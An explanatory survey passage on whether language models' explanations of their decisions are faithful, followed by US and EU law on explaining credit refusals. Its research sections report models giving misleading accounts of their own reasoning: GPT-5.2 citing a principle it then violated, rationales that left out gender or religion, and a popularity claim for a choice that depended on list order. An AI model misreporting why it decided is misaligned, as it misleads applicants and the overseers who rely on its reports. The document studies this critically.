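An explanation can be useful without locating the boundary, provided it helps a reader to guess the model's other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this with normalised simulatability gain (NSG). A predictor, itself a language model, sees a question and the model's answer to it, and then predicts the model's answer to a similar question. It makes one prediction without the model's explanation and one with it:

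NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement in accuracy. An NSG of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it did not help, and a negative value means it misled the predictor.

In the loan example, suppose the predictor is told that the lender refused an applicant with all four problems, and must predict the decision if the applicant corrects each problem alone. Correcting either the short history or the utilisation leads to approval, but correcting either of the other two does not. Without an explanation, the predictor guesses "refusal" each time, but with one it predicts approval for the correction of any problem the explanation names.

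| Explanation of the refusal | Correct predictions | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 | |
| Short history and high utilisation | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| High utilisation | 3 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Delinquency | 1 of 4 | −0.5 |

The 2026 study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects including diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Both questions in a pair came from the same dataset and differed in at most two factors, so the changes were realistic and could involve interacting factors. Five language models served as predictors.

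Every model's explanations helped the predictors, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. But Mayne and colleagues classed about 5% to 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors wrongly predicted the model's second answer after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men when it could have swerved and killed four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved and killed the men again, contrary to its stated principle.

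Most of the gain does not depend on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models, and by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the families. Models therefore have some advantage in explaining themselves, but explanations from outside models delivered roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. An outside model can guess, for example, that high blood sugar pushed another model towards predicting diabetes.

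NSG also depends on how predictable a model is without explanations, so comparing models by their scores is risky. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave more consistently with the rules it states. Predictors' accuracy without any explanation rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which lowered NSG because explanations had less to add. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same kind of test to compare self-explanations with attributions put into words.

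### How the good and bad results fit together

The 2025 study found that models cannot locate their own decision boundaries, and the 2026 study found that models' explanations help others predict their decisions. These findings are compatible because an explanation can identify which factors matter without showing how far they must change. In the loan example, citing "high utilisation" halves the predictor's errors but doesn't indicate what level would be low enough. A model could correctly identify high utilisation as a reason for its refusal and still give the applicant a target that leads to another refusal.

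Explanations can also have a good average NSG despite the omissions that Matton and colleagues found. A hidden preference that shifts approvals by 3.7 points changes few decisions, so an explanation that leaves out religion could still have a high NSG. The averages vary widely by subject, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. An auditor looking for discrimination would learn more from editing only the factor in question than from NSG.

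The models were also different, and later ones may know their boundaries better than o3 did. A record with a few factors is also probably easy to explain. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour in response to real users' requests, and established its causes by editing the requests and rerunning the model. In one case, a model had to choose two shows from a list of 14. It picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

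On cases like these, self-explanations from two models, one small and one large, gave predictors no advantage over reading the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task may explain the difference from the 2026 NSG results. After they trained models on thousands of these edits and the measured results, the models became much better at predicting whether an edit would change their own answers. But a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so the researchers found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. Training the models to write fuller explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations named specific edits that often did not change the answer.

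Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model could test a change to the input directly instead of asking the model what effect it would have. A lender could rerun an application 30 times with a higher income and report how often the model approved it, which would be better evidence than the model's answer.

### When the reader is a person

NSG uses language models as predictors, but applicants are people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and guessed its answer to a follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of the first answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

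Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people predict the model's answers. The evidence for this is weak, since a two-point gain in a study this size could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is much clearer, and it is worrying if people become surer of their predictions without getting many more right. The participants' notes suggest how this happens. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question, but some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

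Language models in the same role gained far more from explanations, about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions both answered, a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. A high NSG is therefore not good evidence that an applicant would understand the decision better.

Language models may also make little use of the explanations they are given. In a related test, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, predictors that saw only a description of the task matched more than 70% of the outputs. Always giving the correct label would have matched 50%, so the predictors shared many of the classifiers' mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. NSG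 subtracts how well a predictor does without the explanation, but it cannot distinguish a useless explanation from a useful one that the predictor did not use.

### Changing the decision to fit the explanation

Another way to make an explanation faithful is to change the decision until the explanation is true of it. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, first distinguish two faults in explanations. An explanation is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. GPT-3.5's explanations of the nursing choice were incomplete because they omitted gender. GPT-4o's explanations of the bake sale were incomplete because they omitted wealth, and close to unsound because they cited the men's tasks.

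Their method deals with incomplete explanations in three steps.

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer.
2. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, decides which of them the explanation cites, and rewrites the question without the others.
3. The first model answers the rewritten question in a new conversation, and its new answer and explanation replace the old ones.

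In the nursing example, the explanation cites skills and age, so the second model removes the candidates' genders. The first model then chooses without that information.

Luo and colleagues tried the method on questions about social bias and on factual questions with a planted hint, such as a remark that the user likes one of the options. The table shows causal concept faithfulness and NSG before and after the removal.

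| Questions | Model | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | NSG before | NSG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.87 | −8.3% | 21.1% |
| Planted hint | Gemma 4 12B | 0.34 | 0.92 | −19.0% | 12.5% |
| Social bias | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Social bias | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| Social bias | Gemma 4 12B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 10.2% | 13.4% |

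The large gains are on the hint questions, which suit the method unusually well because Luo and colleagues used questions where the hint had changed the model's answer, so there was one obvious thing to remove. On the social bias questions, most of the changes were small, and the intervals before and after overlapped. They also report a perfect score for how often explanations cite a hint that changed the answer, but the method guarantees this because it deletes every hint that the explanation does not cite.

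The method depends on the second model to find every relevant concept, judge correctly which ones the explanation cites, and delete the rest without changing what remains. In these experiments, Qwen3.5-27B performed these tasks and also helped to compute the faithfulness scores, so a concept it overlooked could be left out of both the removal and the test. The method also needs the first model to be consistent, but Qwen3.5-9B cited different concepts on different runs, and on the social bias questions the removal introduced about as many hidden influences as it eliminated.

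Concepts also overlap, so deleting a candidate's gender does little if the text still mentions maternity leave. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats concepts as independent. The method could also harm a lender's decisions. If the model's first explanation happened not to mention income, the method would delete income from the application. The model would then make a worse decision on the loan, even if the resulting explanation were complete.

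### Newer models and written rules

Newer models have since replaced many of those in these studies. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested some recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on an easier task. The models were given written rules, such as the US eligibility rules for public housing and food assistance, and explained refusals under them. They did not need to know anything about their own behaviour.

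A true explanation could still be bad advice. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma 4 12B correctly explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the authority would refuse it because of the home.

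A single reason is enough for recourse only if it shares a factor with every other reason for the refusal. The loan model meets this condition, because every set of factors that guarantees the refusal contains the short history and the high utilisation. But in six of the seven real rule systems that Arunkumar studied, at least 95% of the refusals with several correct reasons had no single reason that was enough.

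The most advanced models cited enough factors in 92% to 99% of such refusals that some change to those factors would reverse the decision. Some small open models did so less than half the time. Reasoning step by step helped, but most models that reasoned this way still struggled with refusals that had four or more independent reasons. When Arunkumar asked a language model to judge whether the stated reasons were correct, it passed nearly every explanation. A strong judge caught the failures when he asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

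Arunkumar recommends building explanations from the decision rules and judging them by whether acting on them works. A lender that decides by an explicit formula can check every letter this way before sending it. If a language model makes the decision, the lender has to estimate the effect of each change by running the application through the model repeatedly.

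## Choosing the reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

A lender that checks its letters against its decision rules still has to choose which reasons to give. US lenders have had to give reasons since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976. The duty applies when a lender refuses an application, closes an account, worsens an account's terms or declines to raise a credit limit. A lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

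The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules under the Act. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) describes two main purposes of the notice. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake in the lender's information. The legislative history, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity*, gives examples of reasons worth knowing, such as a short residence in the area, a recent change of job or too much existing debt.

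### What a notice must contain

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the notice to be specific and to give the principal reasons. A lender cannot just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official interpretation, in *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant (the interpretation's example is the age of a car).

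The rules do not set a number of reasons, though the interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A notice can therefore comply by identifying the factors that mattered, without saying what would have changed the result. One that reads "credit utilisation" need not give the applicant's utilisation, the level that would have been acceptable, or even whether the figure was too high or too low.

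The reasons must also come from the stage that the applicant failed. If someone passes the scoring model but a loan officer refuses them, the notice must give the officer's reasons. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

Many applicants receive a second list in the same letter. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision, so the list cannot replace the reasons for the refusal.

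### The rules after the changes of 2025 and 2026

Neither the Act nor Regulation B exempts complicated models. The 2022 circular stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. An endnote said that methods for explaining a finished model, such as SHAP, produce approximations that lenders must be able to validate. It added that validation might be impossible for less interpretable models. In 2023, a second CFPB circular told lenders not to tick a reason on the agency's sample form unless it was specific and accurate.

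The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said it would issue guidance only where that guidance was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" and said it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require.

Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, because the circulars were interpretations and created no duties of their own. But the endnote on validation is gone, and it came closest in these documents to requiring lenders to test their explanation methods.

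A larger change took effect on 21 July 2026, when the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under this test, a lending rule that didn't mention race or sex could still be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Neutral criteria can still be unlawful if someone designed or applied them as proxies to intentionally favour or disadvantage such a group, according to the amended commentary quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

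Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule left the notice requirements and the ban on intentional discrimination in place. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* still has its section on notifications in the version effective from 21 July 2026.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in Washington in May 2026, did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October, according to Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Lenders must follow the amended regulation unless a court sets it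 aside.

### Two example methods

The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring model, but requires neither. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The average can be over applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score, or over all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to those of either method.

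The two methods can give different results. Suppose a lender's scorecard gives more points to safer applicants, and a refused applicant has the points in the second column.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Utilisation | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 28 | 30 |

The applicant loses the most points on utilisation when compared with people who barely passed (15, against 10 for payment history), but on payment history when compared with everyone (25, against 20 for utilisation). Most people in this example pay on time, but those who barely passed often do not, so late payment is less unusual among them. A lender could lawfully list either factor first.

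Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. In the loan model, 4 points belong to the combination of short history and high utilisation, and neither method has a rule for splitting them between the two factors.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues designed their procedure for models with interactions of this kind. It has four steps.

1. Combine closely related factors into groups that correspond to reasons an applicant would recognise, such as several measures of late payment.
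2. Choose an approved record as the reference.
3. Divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference among the groups by Shapley values, switching each group as a whole.
4. Report the groups with the largest contributions.

They tested it on simulated credit card data with ten factors, a cutoff at a 25% probability of default, and a favourable reference record with a probability of 1.6%. One refused applicant had a predicted probability of 85.8%. Without grouping, the two largest contributions were the number of accounts recently past due (31.3% of the difference from the reference record) and the amount past due (28.9%). A notice with two reasons would have given the same problem twice and left out the age of the applicant's credit history (26.5%). With grouping, late payment came first at 75.7% and the age of the credit history second at 30.2%. These shares add up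 to more than 100% because the applicant's balances and utilisation counted slightly in their favour.

Grouping inputs makes the kind of problem clearer in the letter, but it can leave the applicant less sure which entry to check. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large contribution from a group containing balance, credit limit and utilisation does not show whether the letter should name a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation.

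The other refused applicant in the Wells Fargo example was much closer to approval, with a predicted probability of 29.4%. The age of the credit history accounted for 59.4% of the difference from the reference and inquiries for 36.2%, so the notice would list the age of the history first, even though only time can change it. But the reference was far inside the approved region. The applicant differed from it by 3.24 in log-odds but missed the cutoff by only 0.22. The three inquiries in the past year contributed about 1.0, and the model's score rises almost linearly with their number, so one fewer inquiry would probably have led to approval.

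Nair and colleagues also constrained their neural network so that its predicted risk could never fall when late payments or inquiries increased, or when the credit history was shorter. Without this constraint, a lender might have to defend a notice that lists too few late payments as a reason for refusal. The constraint did not reduce accuracy on new records. The constrained network ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for an unconstrained one.

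They also object to models whose scores change abruptly, including the common scorecards that divide a factor into ranges, because two nearly identical applicants can get very different predictions. A smooth score would only partly solve this, because the cutoff would still separate some nearly identical applicants.

Shanklin and colleagues chose this procedure as a case study because it comes from a bank, which later applied for a patent on it. Upstart and the software companies Fiddler and H2O.ai have also proposed ways to produce reasons for notices, but they publish less detail about how their tools work. FinRegLab, a research organisation, and the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested tools of this kind in 2023. The 2026 studies by Shanklin and colleagues and by Sudjianto and Burakov examine an earlier step, the choice of what the reasons should measure.

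### The notice for the loan model

Under the four steps, each factor in the loan model forms its own group, because no two measure the same thing. Delinquency and inquiries have the largest Shapley values when measured against the reference with none of the four problems, so a notice with two reasons lists those two.

Correcting only one of the factors the notice lists would have led to another refusal, while correcting only utilisation, which the notice leaves out, would have brought approval. Shanklin and colleagues add that if the utilisation entry was wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. This defeats one of Congress's purposes in requiring notices.

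A notice with four reasons would avoid the omission here, but only because the model has just four factors. Most real models have more, so a four-reason notice would leave some out. Listing all four would also leave the applicant to guess which ones to correct.

The official interpretation does not define "principal," so it is unclear whether the two-reason notice would break the rule against leaving out a principal reason. If the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of the score, the notice is complete. If they are the problems without which the applicant would have been approved, the notice omits both of them and names two factors that do not qualify.

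### Which choices the law's purposes support

To try to settle such questions, Shanklin and colleagues looked to the form of the notice, the rules for its content and the purposes of the law. They first worked out the criterion by which the Wells Fargo procedure selects a notice. If random groups of factors were replaced with the reference values, using the weights that produce Shapley values, the selected notice would be the one for which the share of named factors replaced correlates most closely with the fall in the score. In the loan model, this correlation is 0.69 for a notice naming delinquency and inquiries and 0.43 for one naming short history and high utilisation.

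They find good support for choosing a reference close to the cutoff. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. The first official example uses applicants who barely passed. Applicants who want to qualify also need to know where they fell short of that standard, which may differ from where they fall short of an ideal record. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference close to the cutoff, although their illustration uses a much more favourable one.

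This choice can change the notice in the loan model. The highest score the lender approves is 5.5, and three records have that score. Each shows delinquency and inquiries, and at most one of the other two problems.

| Reference | Delinquency | Inquiries | Short history | High utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four problems (score 0) | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Average over the three records that score 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
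| Short history and high utilisation only (score 4) | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the refused applicant is compared with the records that barely pass, delinquency and inquiries account for none of the difference, because those approved applicants have them too. The notice would name short history and high utilisation, and correcting either brings approval. But the lender also approves the record in the last row, and comparing the applicant with that record produces the original notice again. Moving the reference closer to the cutoff will not help if the lender counts a score of 4 as close and most of its approved applicants in that range have this record.

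Shanklin and colleagues find no such support for a particular treatment of joint effects. Splitting the 4 points is a sensible way to divide a score because it avoids counting them twice. But the rules don't require the notice to state how much each factor contributed, so they don't make a factor's share of the score the test of whether it is a principal reason. The notice is also meant to help people improve their record or find errors. That aim favours the factors whose correction would help them most, and splitting a joint effect can move those factors down the list.

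Shanklin and colleagues' example of a penalty for either of two problems counts against an alternative method, which ranks factors by how far the score falls when each one alone is corrected. Suppose a lender adds 7 points if the record shows late payments, a bankruptcy or both, adds 1 point for recent inquiries, and refuses anyone above 6. An applicant with all three problems scores 8. Correcting the late payments or the bankruptcy alone changes nothing, while correcting the inquiries lowers the score by 1. The method would therefore rank inquiries first, although the lender would still refuse the applicant without them. The Shapley values, which are 3.5 each for the late payments and the bankruptcy and 1 for the inquiries, explain the refusal much better.

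Neither ranking serves every applicant, and Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement. They conclude that a lender that ranks by shares must justify this by showing why shares should decide what the notice discloses and how the result helps the applicant. In both examples, if the lender reran the record with each named factor corrected, one at a time, before sending the letter, it would at least see that no single named correction is enough.

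### When the comparison applicants change

A lender that follows the advice to compare refused applicants with people who barely passed must still choose which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much this choice matters using simulated credit bureau records. They explained 400 refusals in each of five runs, comparing each refused applicant with 50 approved ones whose scores were just inside the cutoff. In one version they drew the 50 at random from that range, and in the other they took the 50 most similar to the applicant, measured by how often the model's decision trees put both records in the same leaf.

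One refused applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The table gives the log-odds contributions of the three groups of factors that changed most.

| Comparison applicants | Delinquency | Revolving credit | Age of credit history | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random near the cutoff | 1.87 | −0.07 | 0.40 | 1.76 |
| 50 most similar near the cutoff | 0.61 | 1.14 | 0.00 | 1.75 |

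Revolving credit means card balances, limits and utilisation. The random group had the same average utilisation as the applicant, but only 54% of its members had a delinquency, so delinquency stood out. Everyone in the similar group had a delinquency, but their utilisation averaged 27%, so the applicant's card use stood out instead. The model, the applicant and the refusal were the same in both cases. With the random group, revolving credit counted slightly in the applicant's favour, so the notice would not mention it.

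Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. Across all refused applicants, the leading reason changed for 32%. The most common change was from delinquency to revolving credit, for 11% of applicants, while 5% changed in the opposite direction. Errors in the model changed the leading reason far less often. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the same comparison applicants but replaced the fitted model with the true risk formula, which they knew from writing the simulation, the leading reason changed for 6.8% of applicants.

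They treat the choice between the two groups as a policy choice that Shapley values cannot settle. The random group is closer to the first official example, which averages over everyone who barely passed. A lender that uses the similar group instead would have to argue that its results are "substantially similar", which is harder if a third of the leading reasons differ. But the similar group has a practical advantage. Applicants with delinquencies are compared to others who were approved despite having them, which points to what the approved applicants did better.

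The random comparison also produced a reason that would confuse the applicant. The age of the credit history made the second-largest contribution, so a notice with two reasons would name it. The applicant's oldest account was 294 months old, while those in the comparison group averaged 81 months. Sudjianto and Burakov had built their simulation so that a younger credit history lowers the risk for people with high utilisation, and the attribution correctly reflected this. But a lender may write "length of credit history" without stating the direction, and almost anyone would think that meant the history was too short. The condition that Nair and colleagues put on their network would have prevented this, because a longer history could then never add to the applicant's risk.

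## What European law asks an explanation to say

EU data protection law lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision but, unlike the US rules on notices, does not require a list of principal reasons. In 2025 the EU's highest court suggested that the explanation could state how far different data would have changed the result.

The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals with this regulation in mind. Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles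 the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

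The agency had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. It had also given her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the operator had refused her based on the agency's assessment. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had infringed the GDPR. The agency disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough, and CK sued again.

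The Viennese court hearing this case asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value the formula gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also included a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. The court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR requires.

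The Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). It found "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's own case. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a variation in their data would have led to a different result.

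In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court says that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The matching paragraph in the English text of the judgment covers only which data were used. This difference matters little, because the ruling itself requires an explanation of the procedure by which the company used the data.

The judgment comes closest to requiring faithfulness in the words "actually applied". The Viennese court saw clear signs that "equal weighting", though easy to understand and fair-sounding, did not describe the assessment behind the refusal. The CJEU held that if the two results differed, the agency would have to explain the difference. CK can also demand the credit profile that the operator received, but she can't rerun the calculation because the Court did not require the agency to give her the formula.

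### Which explanations would be enough

Suppose the refused applicant in the loan model asks for an explanation under Article 15. The Shapley values of 3, 2.5, 2 and 2 would show which data the lender used and how much of the score is attributed to each factor, but not how far a variation in the data would have changed the result. The statement "Lower utilisation would have led to approval" would provide this, but it omits the other three factors, so the applicant would not learn which other data the lender used.

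The lender could cover both points by naming all four factors and reporting what would have happened if each one alone had been different. It could add that clearing the delinquency and the inquiries together would also have worked. The letter would be the same however the lender splits the 4 joint points. With hundreds of factors, the lender would have to select which ones to report, and the Court gave no rule for doing so. The German consumer federation vzbv notes that the judgment contains no concrete list of what a company must provide.

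The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to fill this gap with draft guidance in April 2026. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) that the authority expects companies to publish a general explanation before any decision and to give a personal one on request. The personal explanation should include the data used as factors, their weights in that decision, intermediate results such as scores, and the relationship between the data and the outcome.

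The authority discusses SHAP and LIME as ways to calculate the weights, and counterfactuals as a way to show what would have to change. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the authority does not treat any of them as sufficient. The draft cites a study that found no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person to control it, so companies may have to add information. The authority sees no adequate technique for the most opaque models, and it wants companies to determine whether they can explain such a model before they use it.

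It also rejects self-explanations by language models, because a model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. For example, a model that says the square root of 9 is 3 because 3 times 3 is 9 has justified its answer without describing how it got there. Mayne and colleagues' results don't support so strict a view, since self-explanations did help to predict models' other answers. But those results are averages, and a refused applicant is asking about one decision. The loan explanations that omitted religion show how an explanation of a single decision can go wrong.

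One of the authority's examples falls short of what the Court suggested. It replaces "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" with a plain statement that the lender rejected the application and that the loan amount had the greatest impact. The new sentence is much easier to read, but the applicant still can't tell whether a smaller loan would have been approved, or how much smaller it needed to be. The authority also tells companies to avoid "may", "could" and "possibly", words an Amsterdam court found too unclear. A lender that wants to write "a loan of €8,000 would have been approved" without any of those words has to run the model first.

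The draft also mentions a Finnish man whom a lender automatically refused a loan. After asking for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. This was useless as advice, because he could change neither fact, but it gave him very strong grounds for contesting the decision. A search limited to changes the applicant could make would not have found it.

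### Trade secrets

Austrian law used to generally deny people access to their data if this would compromise a company's trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

This is of limited help to CK. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, points out that consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data. At least one German court has gone further. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, held that the explanation must cover which data affect the score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrets do not justify withholding this. The Dutch authority would let a company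 limit an explanation to protect a secret or prevent manipulation, but only if the company had a concrete reason and told the person that it had left something out and why.

Counterfactuals should be easier to disclose than weights, because each one reveals the model's output for a single changed record, which gives a competitor little to copy.

### When a score is itself a decision

The operator, not Dun & Bradstreet Austria, refused CK the contract. In such cases each company can leave the explanation to the other, because the agency only supplied a number and its customer does not know how the agency calculated it. The CJEU had dealt with this problem on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding*, a case involving Germany's largest credit agency, a private company that holds data on about 68 million people. The Court ruled that calculating a score automatically is itself an automated decision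 if the recipient gives the score a decisive role in entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The agency must then provide the explanation.

German courts have had to work out what counts as decisive. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the Bamberg Regional Court inferred that the score was decisive from how SCHUFA markets it and from letters written by banks. The court held that the score need not be the only reason for a refusal.

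The case then returned from Luxembourg to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden. The state data protection commissioner had originally declined to act because SCHUFA's answers seemed sufficient, according to the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland. On 19 November 2025 the court disagreed and held that SCHUFA had to explain the specific factors and weights behind a score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

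Article 22 may still not apply if a bank employee really assesses the application and treats the score as one consideration among several, even though the score affected the result.

### Two newer rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, fills part of that gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from one of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud, as the Polish news site Dziennik.pl explains. If the decision significantly affects someone and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only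 where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

The date from which people can use Article 86 is open to argument. Under the 2024 text, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have since postponed the requirements for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Those requirements are in Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, on remedies, so an applicant could argue that the postponement does not delay Article 86. A lender could reply that Chapter III also contains the rule that makes a listed system high-risk, so Article 86 has no such system to cover until December 2027. It is safer to rely on the later date, and until then a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

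Consumer credit has a more specific rule, Article 18 of Directive 2023/2225, which applies from 20 November 2026. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask for a review. A lender that refuses credit must tell the consumer if the assessment was automated and how to contest it.

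"Involves" is a much easier condition to meet than the GDPR's "solely", so a loan officer's signature does not remove the right. But the directive does not mention variations in the data, and a lender could plausibly comply by giving an attribution in words. The details also depend on national law. The Dutch finance ministry, for example, consulted the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, on its draft rules in January 2026 and received the authority's *Wetgevingstoets concept voor implementatie herziene richtlijn consumentenkrediet* (2026) in April.

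### Drivers who did not know that software had decided

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from its French counterpart, CNIL. The fine is the largest so far for automated decisions under Article 22. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. No person assessed these cases, and the drivers lost their income from the platform. The investigation began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers.

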